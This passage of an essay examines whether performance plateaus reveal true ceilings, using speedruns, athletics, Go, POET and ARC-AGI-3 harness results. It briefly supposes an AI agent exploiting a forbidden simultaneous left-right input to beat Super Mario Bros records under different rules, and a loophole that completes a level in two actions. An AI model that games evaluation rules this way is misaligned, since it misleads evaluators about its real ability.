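After 50 records, the first and last rows differ by only seven percentage points, which would be hard to notice in a chart of a single game. But one row implies that record times will eventually fall to zero, and the other implies that they will never fall far below half the first record. A β of −1.1 is outside the interval for the average, but Erdil and Sevilla estimated that β varies between categories with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so some games could well have a β of −1.1.

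The estimate also depends on how much of the record history is used. When Erdil and Sevilla used only the first ten records in each category, the average β was −1.297, and its whole interval was below −1. With the α from that fit, the floor would be about 64% of the first record. Someone analysing the games at that point would have been confident that a positive floor existed, but would have lost that confidence after 40 more records.

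### Why a limit of zero is impossible

A game's character has a maximum speed, and the console takes time to draw each frame. Every category therefore has a minimum completion time above zero, whatever value of β fits its records best.

The formula also approaches zero slowly. With β at −0.934, the time would fall to half of the first record at about record number 750, and to a tenth of it only after 6.7 million records. No game will ever have that many, so the limit of zero depends on a part of the curve that nobody can observe. The power law has to break down before then, but the first 50 records don't show where.

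Within the observed range, the pattern is still useful for short-term forecasts, which don't require knowing the floor. Erdil and Sevilla combined it with a simple model of the time between records to forecast the record eight weeks ahead. Their average error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for always predicting no change.

The choice of categories may also make progress look more durable than it usually is. Erdil and Sevilla included only categories with at least 50 records, so a game whose players found a perfect route after 12 records would not be in the data. They repeated the analysis with 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games and got similar results, but those categories also had at least 50 records each.

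### Machine-learning benchmarks up to 2021

Erdil and Sevilla also collected results on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021 and fitted almost the same regression to the 254 that had at least four successive records. They measured progress by the log-odds of the error rate, log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, reducing errors from 20% to 10% counts about as much as from 2% to 0.9%. As before, a β below −1 would mean that errors level off above zero.

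The average β was −0.573, which the researchers rounded to −0.5, and the interval was entirely above −1. They inferred that the benchmarks were generally far from the lowest achievable error rate. They also suspected that this rate was above zero for most benchmarks, in which case the trend could not continue forever.

This was a reasonable description of 2021, and AI systems did go on to improve a great deal. But the large room for improvement in 2021 wouldn't necessarily last long. By the time of Akhtar and colleagues' study, for example, the top models scored close to 100% on MATH-500. That study mostly covers newer tests than the ones Erdil and Sevilla used, so it doesn't directly check the 2021 inference, but it does show how quickly models can approach the maximum score on a benchmark.

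A power law gives little warning partly because it is expressed in records rather than years. If laboratories publish new results more often, a benchmark moves along the same curve faster. The benchmark histories were also very short, averaging fewer than four improvements each in the fit. Ten speedrun records were too few to get the sign of β + 1 right, so an average over much shorter series needs caution, even though it includes more of them.

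### Estimating a limit from the spread among top performers

Another method is to look at how the best results are spread out now, rather than at the history of the record. If hundreds of sprinters have best times just short of the record and almost nobody is faster, they may be running into a limit. If the number of sprinters falls gradually as times get faster, the limit is probably further away, or there may not be one. Einmahl and Magnus applied this method to 28 athletics events in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006).

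Extreme-value theory describes the upper tail of a distribution. Choose a high threshold u and look only at results above it. For a wide range of distributions, the share of those results that exceed u by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ measures how spread out the top results are, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the share reaches zero at a finite score:

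endpoint = u + σ / (−ξ).

*Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) uses the same formula for swimming. If ξ is zero or positive, the distribution has no endpoint.

Suppose a game has many expert players, the threshold is 100 points, and σ is 5. The next table shows what different values of ξ imply for the players who score above 100.

| ξ | Share above 105 | Share above 110 | Endpoint |
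|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 110 |
| −0.25 | 32% | 6% | 120 |
| −0.1 | 35% | 11% | 150 |
| −0.05 | 36% | 12% | 200 |
| 0 | 37% | 14% | None |

The last three rows are almost the same below 110 points. With 200 players above the threshold, the standard error of an 11% share is about 2 percentage points, so a researcher could not determine from these shares whether the endpoint is 150, 200 or infinite. The endpoint estimate is much steadier when the tail ends abruptly. Changing ξ from −0.5 to −0.45 moves the endpoint only from 110 to 111.

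Sprinting has enough data for the method to work fairly well. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used up to five annual best times from each of 5,618 men and 2,528 women. They estimated ξ at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women.

| 100 metres | World record | Estimated limit | 95% lower bound on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.58 s | 9.56 s | 9.49 s |
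| Women | 10.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

The men's record is therefore probably close to the limit, although Einmahl and He say that someone could well run faster than 9.56 seconds. They also credit their large sample for much of the estimate's precision. A typical AI leaderboard has far fewer entries, and many of them are versions of the same few models.

Einmahl and Magnus describe their limit as what is possible with today's knowledge, equipment and drug laws. In a game, the corresponding estimate would be the best score players could reach with their current methods, and V* could be much higher. For instance, an endpoint estimated from the conventional agents in Craftax-Classic might easily have been below SCALAR's diamond rate.

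### When a result differs from what the performer could do

A top performer's result may also misrepresent that person's ability. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) examines this problem in Olympic weightlifting. Competitors announce the weight before each of three attempts at a lift, and only the heaviest success counts. A lifter who succeeds at 180 and 185 kilograms and then fails at 190 gets a result of 185, but might have lifted 188.

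Leonelli used 117,892 lifting attempts to estimate the heaviest weight each competitor could have lifted on the day. The model also uses the weights that lifters announced, because lifters know roughly how strong they are. The estimated ceiling for men who weigh 110 kilograms is only 1% to 3% above the heaviest recent lifts. For women at 86 kilograms, the gap is 12% in one lift and 16% in the other.

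Using only the best successful lifts would have put the men's ceilings 6 and 12 kilograms higher. Every attempt involves some luck, so on days that end with a success the best lift tends to overstate the lifter's strength, even though a successful lift shows only the minimum that someone could do.

The endpoint formula is also a problem here because it goes to infinity as ξ approaches zero from below. Leonelli therefore also reports the probability that a ceiling exists, which is above 99.9% for the men but 96% and 94% for the women's two lifts.

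### Super Mario Bros. and the tool-assisted run

For some video games, tool-assisted runs are a better standard than other people's results. To make one, someone programs the button presses for each frame in an emulator and revises them until the run is as fast as possible. The result shows how fast a player could be if they never made a mistake and could react within a single frame.

*Super Mario Bros.*, released in 1985, has one of the most competitive speedrun leaderboards. The tool-assisted time under the rules for human players is 4 minutes 54.265 seconds. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reports in *Забавный маскарад обернулся историческим прорывом* that the American player Niftski finished in 4:54.299 during a Halloween broadcast in 2026. The game runs at about 60 frames per second, so he was two frames slower than the tool-assisted time, or about 0.01% of the run.

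| Date of record | Time | Frames behind the tool-assisted run |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | 22 |
| January 2025 | 4:54.565 | 18 |
| June 2026 | 4:54.365 | 6 |
| August 2026 | 4:54.332 | 4 |
| Halloween 2026 | 4:54.299 | 2 |

GamesRadar's *It took 490 days but the Super Mario Bros speedrun world record* reports that the record stood for 490 days before January 2025. Players could still improve it, and have since taken off another 16 frames. But the record was only about a third of a second slower than the tool-assisted run, so even a perfect player could barely have improved it. We can measure this gap because the tool-assisted run provides a standard that doesn't depend on how well people were playing.

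The game also shows how an environment can hide improvements. It checks only once every 21 frames whether the player has finished a level, according to GamesRadar's *There's a new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record* and other reports. Suppose one player reaches the end of a level 5 frames after a check and another reaches it 15 frames after. Both have to wait for the next check and start the next level at the same moment, so the first player loses the ten-frame lead. A player gains time only by finishing early enough for the previous check, which saves 21 frames at once.

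The final level has no such rule, so every frame saved there shortens the run. By September 2023, Niftski had no more 21-frame steps to save in the earlier levels, so all the later progress in the table came from the final level.

A tool-assisted run is only a lower bound on the best possible performance, because a faster sequence of button presses may exist. An older comparison in Speed Demos Archive's *Super Mario Bros./Any% Strategy* lists a tool-assisted time of 4:54.28, about one frame slower than the present target. In *Submission #6456*, the notes on a run under similar rules, zdoroviy_antony remarked that the last improvement was recent, probably because few people had tried that category. The 21-frame rule does make further progress harder, because a new trick in any level but the last changes nothing unless it saves enough time to reach an earlier check.

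A record is also the best of many attempts, whereas V* is an average. Digitec's *World record in 'Super Mario Bros.'* reports that the Brazilian player LeKukie had already played the last level perfectly several times, including twice in a row. The difficulty was doing it at the end of an otherwise perfect run. If a player gets through the earlier levels perfectly once in 200 attempts and the last level once in 500, both happen together about once in 100,000 attempts. A typical run by the same player is much slower than the record. Comparing an agent's average with a human record therefore holds the agent to a harder standard than the human met.

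### Which human to compare with in Atari games

The choice of human player can completely change the result. Atari researchers usually report an agent's score as

100% × (agent − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random. The usual figure for "human" is the average score of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Toromanoff and colleagues used the human world record instead.

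In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Random play earns about 2 points, the tester averaged about 30, and the world record is 864. An agent that scores 400 is at about 1,400% on the tester's scale and 46% on the record's scale. Some people have scored twice as much as this agent, even though the first percentage suggests that it far exceeds human ability.

The difference is just as large across the whole set of games. Rainbow's developers reported a median score of more than 200% against the tester, but Rainbow's median against the world record was below 3%, even without a time limit. The two studies also differed in other test conditions, but most of the gap must come from the choice of human.

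If agents levelled off at 100% of the tester's score, that would be almost no evidence of where the environment ceiling is. A plateau at the world record would be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on the game. In *Breakout*, the record is also the maximum, because there are only two walls, each worth 432 points. In a game with no such limit and few serious players, the record could be far below V*.

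### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. For most of its history, nobody could measure whether professionals were getting better. Each game has one winner, so the average win rate among professionals is always 50%, and ratings only compare players with one another.

A much stronger player can provide an outside standard. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used the program KataGo to assess more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they calculated

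decision quality = 100% − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo gives its own choice a 52% chance of winning and the player's choice 49%, the quality of the player's move is 97%. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of each game and controlled for who was playing.

The quality of professional Go players' moves barely changed from 1950 to 2016. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman programs became available in 2017. Professionals' moves then improved sharply.

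Shin and colleagues found several reasons to think that memorizing the programs' moves explained only part of the players' improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded those moves. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that had never been played before. So did players' replies just after an opponent departed from the program's line.

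The old plateau may have lasted partly because trying something new was risky. Before superhuman programs, a move that departed from known play was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, and afterwards the difference was about 0.1. A plausible reason is that players could now check a new idea against a program before using it in a tournament. Shin and colleagues say they have not established the whole causal chain.

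*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that also suggests access to the new programs mattered. Go players in the Korean Army couldn't use them and did not improve significantly, while players who had access did.

The 66-year plateau was therefore a limit of the players, not of Go. It wasn't a fixed limit of the human brain either, since many of the same players improved within a few years. Professionals had learned from one another and from the same historical games, so thousands of them could share a mistake without anyone noticing. A long plateau among highly skilled players is weak evidence of a ceiling if they all learned the game in similar ways.

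Bilalić and colleagues also cite a study in which the improvement levelled off again after less than two years, at about two percentage points. This second plateau is also below the best possible play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against the program. This is only a rough estimate, because the program's rating comes from games against other programs.

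Even the first programs to beat every human had plenty of room to improve. In 2017, a version of AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, AlphaGo Zero beat that same version 89–11 a few months later.

In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues examined more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that quality had mostly improved steadily over four decades. The new neural-network programs of the late 2010s did not produce a noticeable jump among the best players. Strong chess programs had been available since the late 1990s, so players may already have learned much of what they could from a program. The case of Go shows that a long plateau can end suddenly, but it does not show that most plateaus will.

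### Other reasons why records stop or start moving

A record can stand for years because few people are trying to beat it. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros speedrun legend returns to the most competitive category* reports that a player who came back in 2025, after someone offered a $5,000 bounty, set two world records in one day. According to GamesRadar's *The "greatest speedrun accomplishment of all time" is in sight*, another player, LeKukie, had trained on equipment with a noticeable delay between pressing a button and seeing the result. LeKukie became a contender for the record after other players, including Niftski, paid for a proper console. The game had not changed in either case.

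Records also become rarer when players keep making attempts at the same level of skill. A result in the best 10% takes an average of ten attempts to beat, and one in the best 5% takes 20. Erdil and Sevilla show that with a constant rate of attempts and no change in skill, each wait for a new record is typically about 2.7 times as long as the last. Ten more records would require about 22,000 times as many attempts. The progression would soon look like a plateau, even if the game had no ceiling.

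The actual gaps between speedrun records are roughly constant or grow slowly, so players must be improving or making more attempts, or more people must be competing. A steady series of records therefore doesn't prove that skill is steadily increasing. Xataka's *La partida perfecta de 'Super Mario Bros.' está muy cerca de alcanzarse* reports that more than 2,100 people have submitted runs of *Super Mario Bros.* With so many competitors, the best result would tend to improve even if the average player didn't.

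New techniques can spread through a community and affect many players at once. LeKukie holds the controller at an unusual angle that allows faster switching between left and right than a keyboard does. Xataka reports that this has brought some players back to controllers after years in which keyboards dominated. Similarly, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human Go moves became much more like a program's after 2017. When many top players adopt the same technique, their results, like those of similar AI agents, are no longer independent evidence of a limit.

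Rule changes can create or end a plateau. In weightlifting, the heaviest lifts by women who weigh about 86 kilograms date from 2009 and 2012, and nobody has come close to them since. Stricter doping enforcement, rather than a human limit, may explain part of the decline. Leonelli notes that later tests of stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics found 61 doping violations in the sport, 34 of them by medallists. The sport also abolished its weight categories in 2018, along with every record in them. Leonelli's main analysis starts in 2017 because a smooth trend couldn't account for such changes.

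In *Super Mario Bros.*, a seemingly minor rule affects the best known time. The usual rules forbid pressing left and right at the same time. *Submission #7110* (SMBistic, 2021), a tool-assisted run that presses both, takes 4:54.03, about 14 frames less than the target for human players. An AI agent that sent its button presses directly to an emulator could use the same trick unless the evaluator blocked it. It could then beat every human record, and even the supposedly perfect time, because it was playing under different rules.

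## Changing the environment or the agent to find the cause

After 66 years on a plateau, Go professionals began to improve because something changed for the players while the game stayed the same. Researchers can deliberately change either the agent or the environment while keeping the other fixed. They can extend the environment, for example by adding achievements to a list or removing a time limit, or they can give the agent more training, a larger network or a better memory.

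### What each result would support

Suppose several agents level off at a score of 90, and a stronger agent then averages 120 under the same rules. The environment ceiling, V*, can't have been 90, because it is at least as high as any policy's average. It could be 120 or anything higher. This holds however the agent became stronger.

If the stronger agent also scores 90, the cause is still unknown, because 90 may be the best possible score or the agent may have become stronger in a way that didn't help. In the invented exploration game, for example, doubling the agents' memory won't help if they don't know that they need a furnace to smelt iron. A lack of improvement is better evidence of a ceiling when researchers have an outside standard, such as perfect play in Hex.

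Extending the environment is a good test for a scoring ceiling, but a higher score doesn't always show that there was one. If the invented farming economy had twice as much land, every agent's income might double even if there had been no ceiling. It is better evidence of a ceiling if agents that used to tie now get different scores. Removing the time limit in Atari games, for instance, helped only the agents that had been surviving until the limit.

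| Same agents, extended environment | Stronger agent, original environment | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Tied agents separate | No gain | The original scoring or environment was the limit |
| All scores rise together | Little or no gain | A flat payoff, or a skill that all the agents lack |
| No gain | Clear gain | An agent limit |
| Tied agents separate | Clear gain | The agents were below the old ceiling, and the extension also rewarded skills they already had |
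| No gain | No gain | Undecided |

### A system that ran out of new obstacle courses

Evaluators usually have to extend an environment by hand, but some systems do it automatically. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that generates obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It starts with an easy course and an untrained walker. As the walkers improve, POET makes small random changes to their courses, discards those that are too easy or too hard, and keeps the most novel of the rest. Each course has its own walker, but POET regularly tests whether a walker from another course would do better and, if so, copies it over.

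The walkers' scores are a poor measure of overall progress because the courses keep changing. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when the system tests every walker from the run so far on it, and if some walker eventually solves it.

The count can level off either because the system stops creating new challenges or because the walkers can't solve them. Wang and colleagues named both failures in 2019. In the 2020 experiments, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's was still rising steadily when the runs ended at 60,000. Both counts are medians of five runs.

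Wang and colleagues attribute the original plateau to how POET described its courses. A few hand-picked numbers set the roughness of the ground, the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps, so the system gradually ran out of new combinations. The enhanced version draws each course with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes can add new parts to this network, so the terrain can become increasingly detailed.

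### Did the courses or the algorithm make the difference?

The enhanced version also used a different algorithm, so the longer rise doesn't by itself prove that the old courses caused the plateau. One change was in how the system measured novelty. The original compared the hand-picked numbers that described each course. The enhanced version tests all current and archived walkers on each course, ranks them by score, and counts two courses as different if their rankings differ. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and ranks last on flat ground, but it may rank first on a course full of high stumps.

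The other change made it harder for a walker to take over another walker's course. The newcomer had to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after a short period of training. With this rule, the chance that a walker would be replaced fell from about 50% to 22%.

Wang and colleagues tested each change separately on the original type of course.

| Algorithm | Original courses | Courses drawn by a neural network |
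|---|---|---|
| Original | Count levels off after about 20,000 iterations | Not reported |
| New novelty measure only | Similar variety and difficulty, with 82% more computation | Not reported |
| New replacement rule only | Similar variety and difficulty, with 20% less computation | Not reported |
| Both changes | Not reported | Count still rising at 60,000 iterations |

On the original courses, neither change led to greater variety or difficulty. If their effects on computation multiply, the enhanced algorithm would need about 45% more computation than the original to produce the same courses. The new algorithm alone is therefore unlikely to explain why progress lasted at least three times as long.

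However, these tests measured how much computation the system needed to reach a given variety and difficulty, not how the count would have developed over 60,000 iterations. The most useful missing experiment would be to run the enhanced algorithm on the original courses for that long. If the count levelled off again, the limited courses would almost certainly be the cause. The original algorithm couldn't run on the new courses without changes, because its measure of novelty relied on the hand-picked numbers.

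The enhanced system also slowed slightly after about 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the courses becoming harder. A walker has to reach a certain score before the system can make new courses from its current one, and reaching that score took more training. The system could therefore produce fewer new courses per iteration even if plenty of possible courses remained.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't show the data behind it. One could check it by measuring how much training each new course required and how many of the proposed courses were still novel. If the explanation is right, training per course should have risen while novelty did not fall. Wang and colleagues do expect the system to run out of new courses eventually, since a simple walker can physically cross only so many kinds of terrain.

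### Giving the same courses to different learners

In the *Enhanced POET* experiments, Wang and colleagues also selected 15 courses that the system had solved at early, middle and late stages of its runs. They kept each course fixed and tried to train new walkers directly on it, using either POET's own training method or PPO. Each attempt had as much computation as POET had spent on that course and the earlier ones that led to it.

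Direct training worked on early courses but on none of the late ones. Wang and colleagues also tried starting with flat ground and raising the terrain toward its full height in steps of 2%, but this did much worse than POET on the late courses.

POET's walkers completed the late courses, so these failed attempts were due to limits in the agents. A researcher who had seen only the failures might have concluded that the courses were impassable. The failures don't show that POET is better in general, because the researchers chose only courses that POET had already solved.

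In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (2022), Nasir, Beukman and colleagues changed the walkers but kept Enhanced POET's way of generating courses. Some walkers had neural networks with two layers of 20 units, and others had two layers of 40. The walkers with larger networks solved many more new courses, but their progress slowed after about 13,000 iterations.

Nasir and colleagues also tried NEAT, which starts with a very small network and adds units and connections during training. The best version kept solving new courses at a steady rate, so the generator had not run out of new ones when the fixed networks slowed down. This supports the idea that the walkers, rather than a shortage of courses, can limit Enhanced POET.

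The reason for the improvement is less clear. Nasir and colleagues argue that fixed networks eventually become too small for the courses. This fits the comparison between the fixed networks with 20 and 40 units, but the best NEAT version usually had fewer units than either, so its success must have had at least one other cause, such as the different training method or the much larger number of attempts it made on the courses. The evidence is also limited because each method had only two runs, each taking between 50,000 and 200,000 hours of processor time.

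### Draws between chess engines

In chess, changing the starting position can reveal differences between agents that otherwise seem equal. Two strong chess programs draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so testers often use unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage. The programs play each opening twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefits overall.

The table shows an invented example in which engine A is slightly stronger than engine B. Every game that White doesn't win is a draw, and a draw is worth half a point. The last column gives the number of games needed for A's lead to exceed two standard errors.

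| Starting position | A wins as White | B wins as White | A's average score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2% | 1% | 50.25% | About 2,400 |
| Better for White | 60% | 40% | 55% | About 100 |
| Easily winning for White | 100% | 100% | 50% | A never leads |

A's extra skill rarely changes the result when games start from the balanced position. When they start from the position that favours White, A is more likely than the other engine to win as White and to hold a draw as Black. But if the opening favours White too much, both engines win every game as White and they tie again.

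The engines are the same in all three rows, so the difference in results must come from the position. In the balanced position, playing better barely improves the result. Unbalanced openings help testers find the stronger engine, but they exaggerate how much its strength would matter in a normal game.

A long series of draws also doesn't prove that the engines play perfectly. Nobody has solved chess, so testers can't rule out a weakness that the engines share.

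### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a collection of 135 turn-based puzzle games that made it possible to change an agent while keeping the environment fixed. Each game uses a grid of coloured cells and has several levels that get harder. The player receives no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal.

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are playing the game for the first time. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If h is that baseline and a is the agent's number of actions, the score for the level is

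S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The score can't exceed 115%, however efficient the agent is. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115%.)

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last, its score is

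(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 32%.

ARC Prize also caps the score for a game at the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

Because of these limits, 100% is the maximum score, reached at about the baseline's efficiency, and not the score of an average person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 2 of 14 people completed BP35, one of the public games. People who fail a level don't affect its baseline, but they would lose points if ARC Prize scored them the way it scores AIs. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

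The testers also stop an agent when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing at that point would score only 4% for the level. But if the whole game ends there, the agent cannot score on later levels. In a five-level game, an agent that needed six times the baseline on the first level and matched it on the rest would get 94% without the cutoff and zero with it. This is an extreme case, but the cutoff could hide the later success of an agent that learns slowly at first.

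### From less than 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models from four companies scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. At least two people had completed every game without prior training, so the low scores reflected limits of the agents. Without the human results, the scores could also have meant that the games were almost impossible.

The rest of the year confirmed this. All the scores in the table come from ARC Prize's official tests.

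| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two September results came out on the same day and used the same games and model, but their harnesses handled memory differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work.

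The score difference between these harnesses is easy to mistake for progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra therefore scored 55 points higher than Sol under similar conditions, and changing its harness added another 37.

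### Earlier experiments with harnesses

Before the release, ARC Prize commissioned researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0% with or without the Duke harness.

The result in TR87 rules out a ceiling near zero. The result in BP35 alone doesn't identify the cause, because a different harness might have worked. But two people completed BP35 in the human tests, so the limit Opus 4.6 reached there came from the agent, although the experiment doesn't show which skill was missing.

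OpenAI ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and brief notes but had to work out much of its plan again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

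OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. Better memory seems to have helped more than further reasoning about the same situation. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so the contribution of each is unknown.

OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests. The public games are also easier than those in the official test. But ARC Prize later found a large effect from the same kind of change in its own results for Astra, which makes OpenAI's finding more credible.

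The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standardized approach as a way to avoid company-specific settings and keep comparisons fair. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness for ranking models, but researchers need to change the harness to find out why scores have levelled off.

The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed goals, so these experiments can't show how much memory would matter in a more open-ended environment. Changing the harness also affected earnings in CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, but several parts of it changed at once, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of memory.

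### What the gap between Astra's two scores establishes

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at high effort. Comparing the two harnesses at the same effort setting gives a better estimate of the harness's effect.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
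| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

With the Standard harness, the gains become smaller at the highest levels of effort. Moving from medium to high adds 16.2 points, but the next two steps add only 4.5 and 3.4. Astra was still far from the limit of the games, however, since it scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

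Higher spending doesn't explain the improvement either. At maximum effort, the test cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 with the Provider Adapter. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens overall.

The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games, so the shortfall counts as a limit of the agent, which includes both the model and its harness. The model could play much better than it did with the Standard harness, but it didn't keep enough of its earlier work in its notes. A different model might do better with the same harness, and ARC Prize believes that a future AI with human-like general intelligence should be able to do so.

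The size of the gap may be specific to Astra. The official tests don't include GPT-5.6 Sol with the Provider Adapter, so we can't tell whether Sol would have gained as much on the same games. The Provider Adapter changes both how the model keeps its reasoning and how it handles long conversations, and ARC Prize didn't test these changes separately.

### The new ceiling at 100%

The 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the earlier score was not the highest possible, but later agents can improve on it by at most 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the score as reaching the benchmark's limit.

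Astra was already more efficient than the score can show. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without limits, the formula would give an agent 400% for completing a level in half as many actions as the baseline, and 1,600% for completing it in a quarter as many. With the limits, both agents get 115% for the level, and 100% for the game if they do this on every level.

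ARC Prize sensibly set these limits to keep any one level from dominating the whole test. Without them, an agent that found a loophole and completed a 20-action level in two actions would score 10,000% on that level. But the limits also hide genuine improvements over human efficiency.

They can also hide a weak level. An agent that gets 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game can take up to about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still receive 100% for the game. This is partly because ARC Prize raised the limit for each level from 100% to 115% in April 2026, so that one poor level would matter less. At the same time, it changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a point, but scores were then far from the ceiling. The changes matter more for an agent near 100%.

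ARC Prize could keep measuring progress on the same games by comparing action counts directly. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes an "optimal playthrough", an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules. A new player usually needs some actions to discover the rules, so even a perfect agent may not match this number. Like the clairvoyant's profit in the stocking problem, it can exaggerate how much improvement is possible.

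Evaluators would have to extend the environment again to test whether agents can do more than finish these puzzles efficiently. ARC Prize notes that the current games have closed-ended rules and goals, and it is considering testing open-ended innovation in its next benchmark.

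## What plateaus show about the returns to intelligence

The experiments on ARC-AGI-3 could explain why scores had levelled off in one set of games. People who argue about the future of AI disagree about a broader question, whether a much more intelligent system would achieve much more in the world than people do. Some think human experts already do certain tasks about as well as anyone could. Others think most apparent limits come from the people and machines that have tried so far. There is now useful evidence on two of the disputed tasks, persuasion and forecasting.

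### Two reasons why extra intelligence might add little

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Part of their argument is that AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess, in only a few real-world tasks. In many others, they expect a lot of unavoidable error because the outcome depends partly on chance, and they think trained people are already close to the lowest error possible.

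They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In other words, they expect V* for both tasks to be only a little higher than what trained people achieve.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised a different possibility in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is that more intelligence helps little when something else a task needs is scarce. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he points out that an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks what tasks need besides intelligence, and which of those things will run short once intelligence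 is plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive model based on his essay, lists five possible limits: the time experiments take, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human resistance or involvement, and physical laws.

Suppose a drug project takes ten years. Researchers spend four of them deciding what to try and six running trials. If an AI speeds up only the decisions,

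total time = 4 / speed + 6.

An AI that decides ten times as fast shortens the project to 6.4 years, and one that decides 100 times as fast shortens it to 6.04. The additional speed barely shortens the project, even though the AI may be far better than any person at making these decisions. But a better decision-maker might also see that half the trials are unnecessary, which would cut the total to about three years. Amodei expects something like this. He thinks other factors will limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that AI will find ways around many of them over time.

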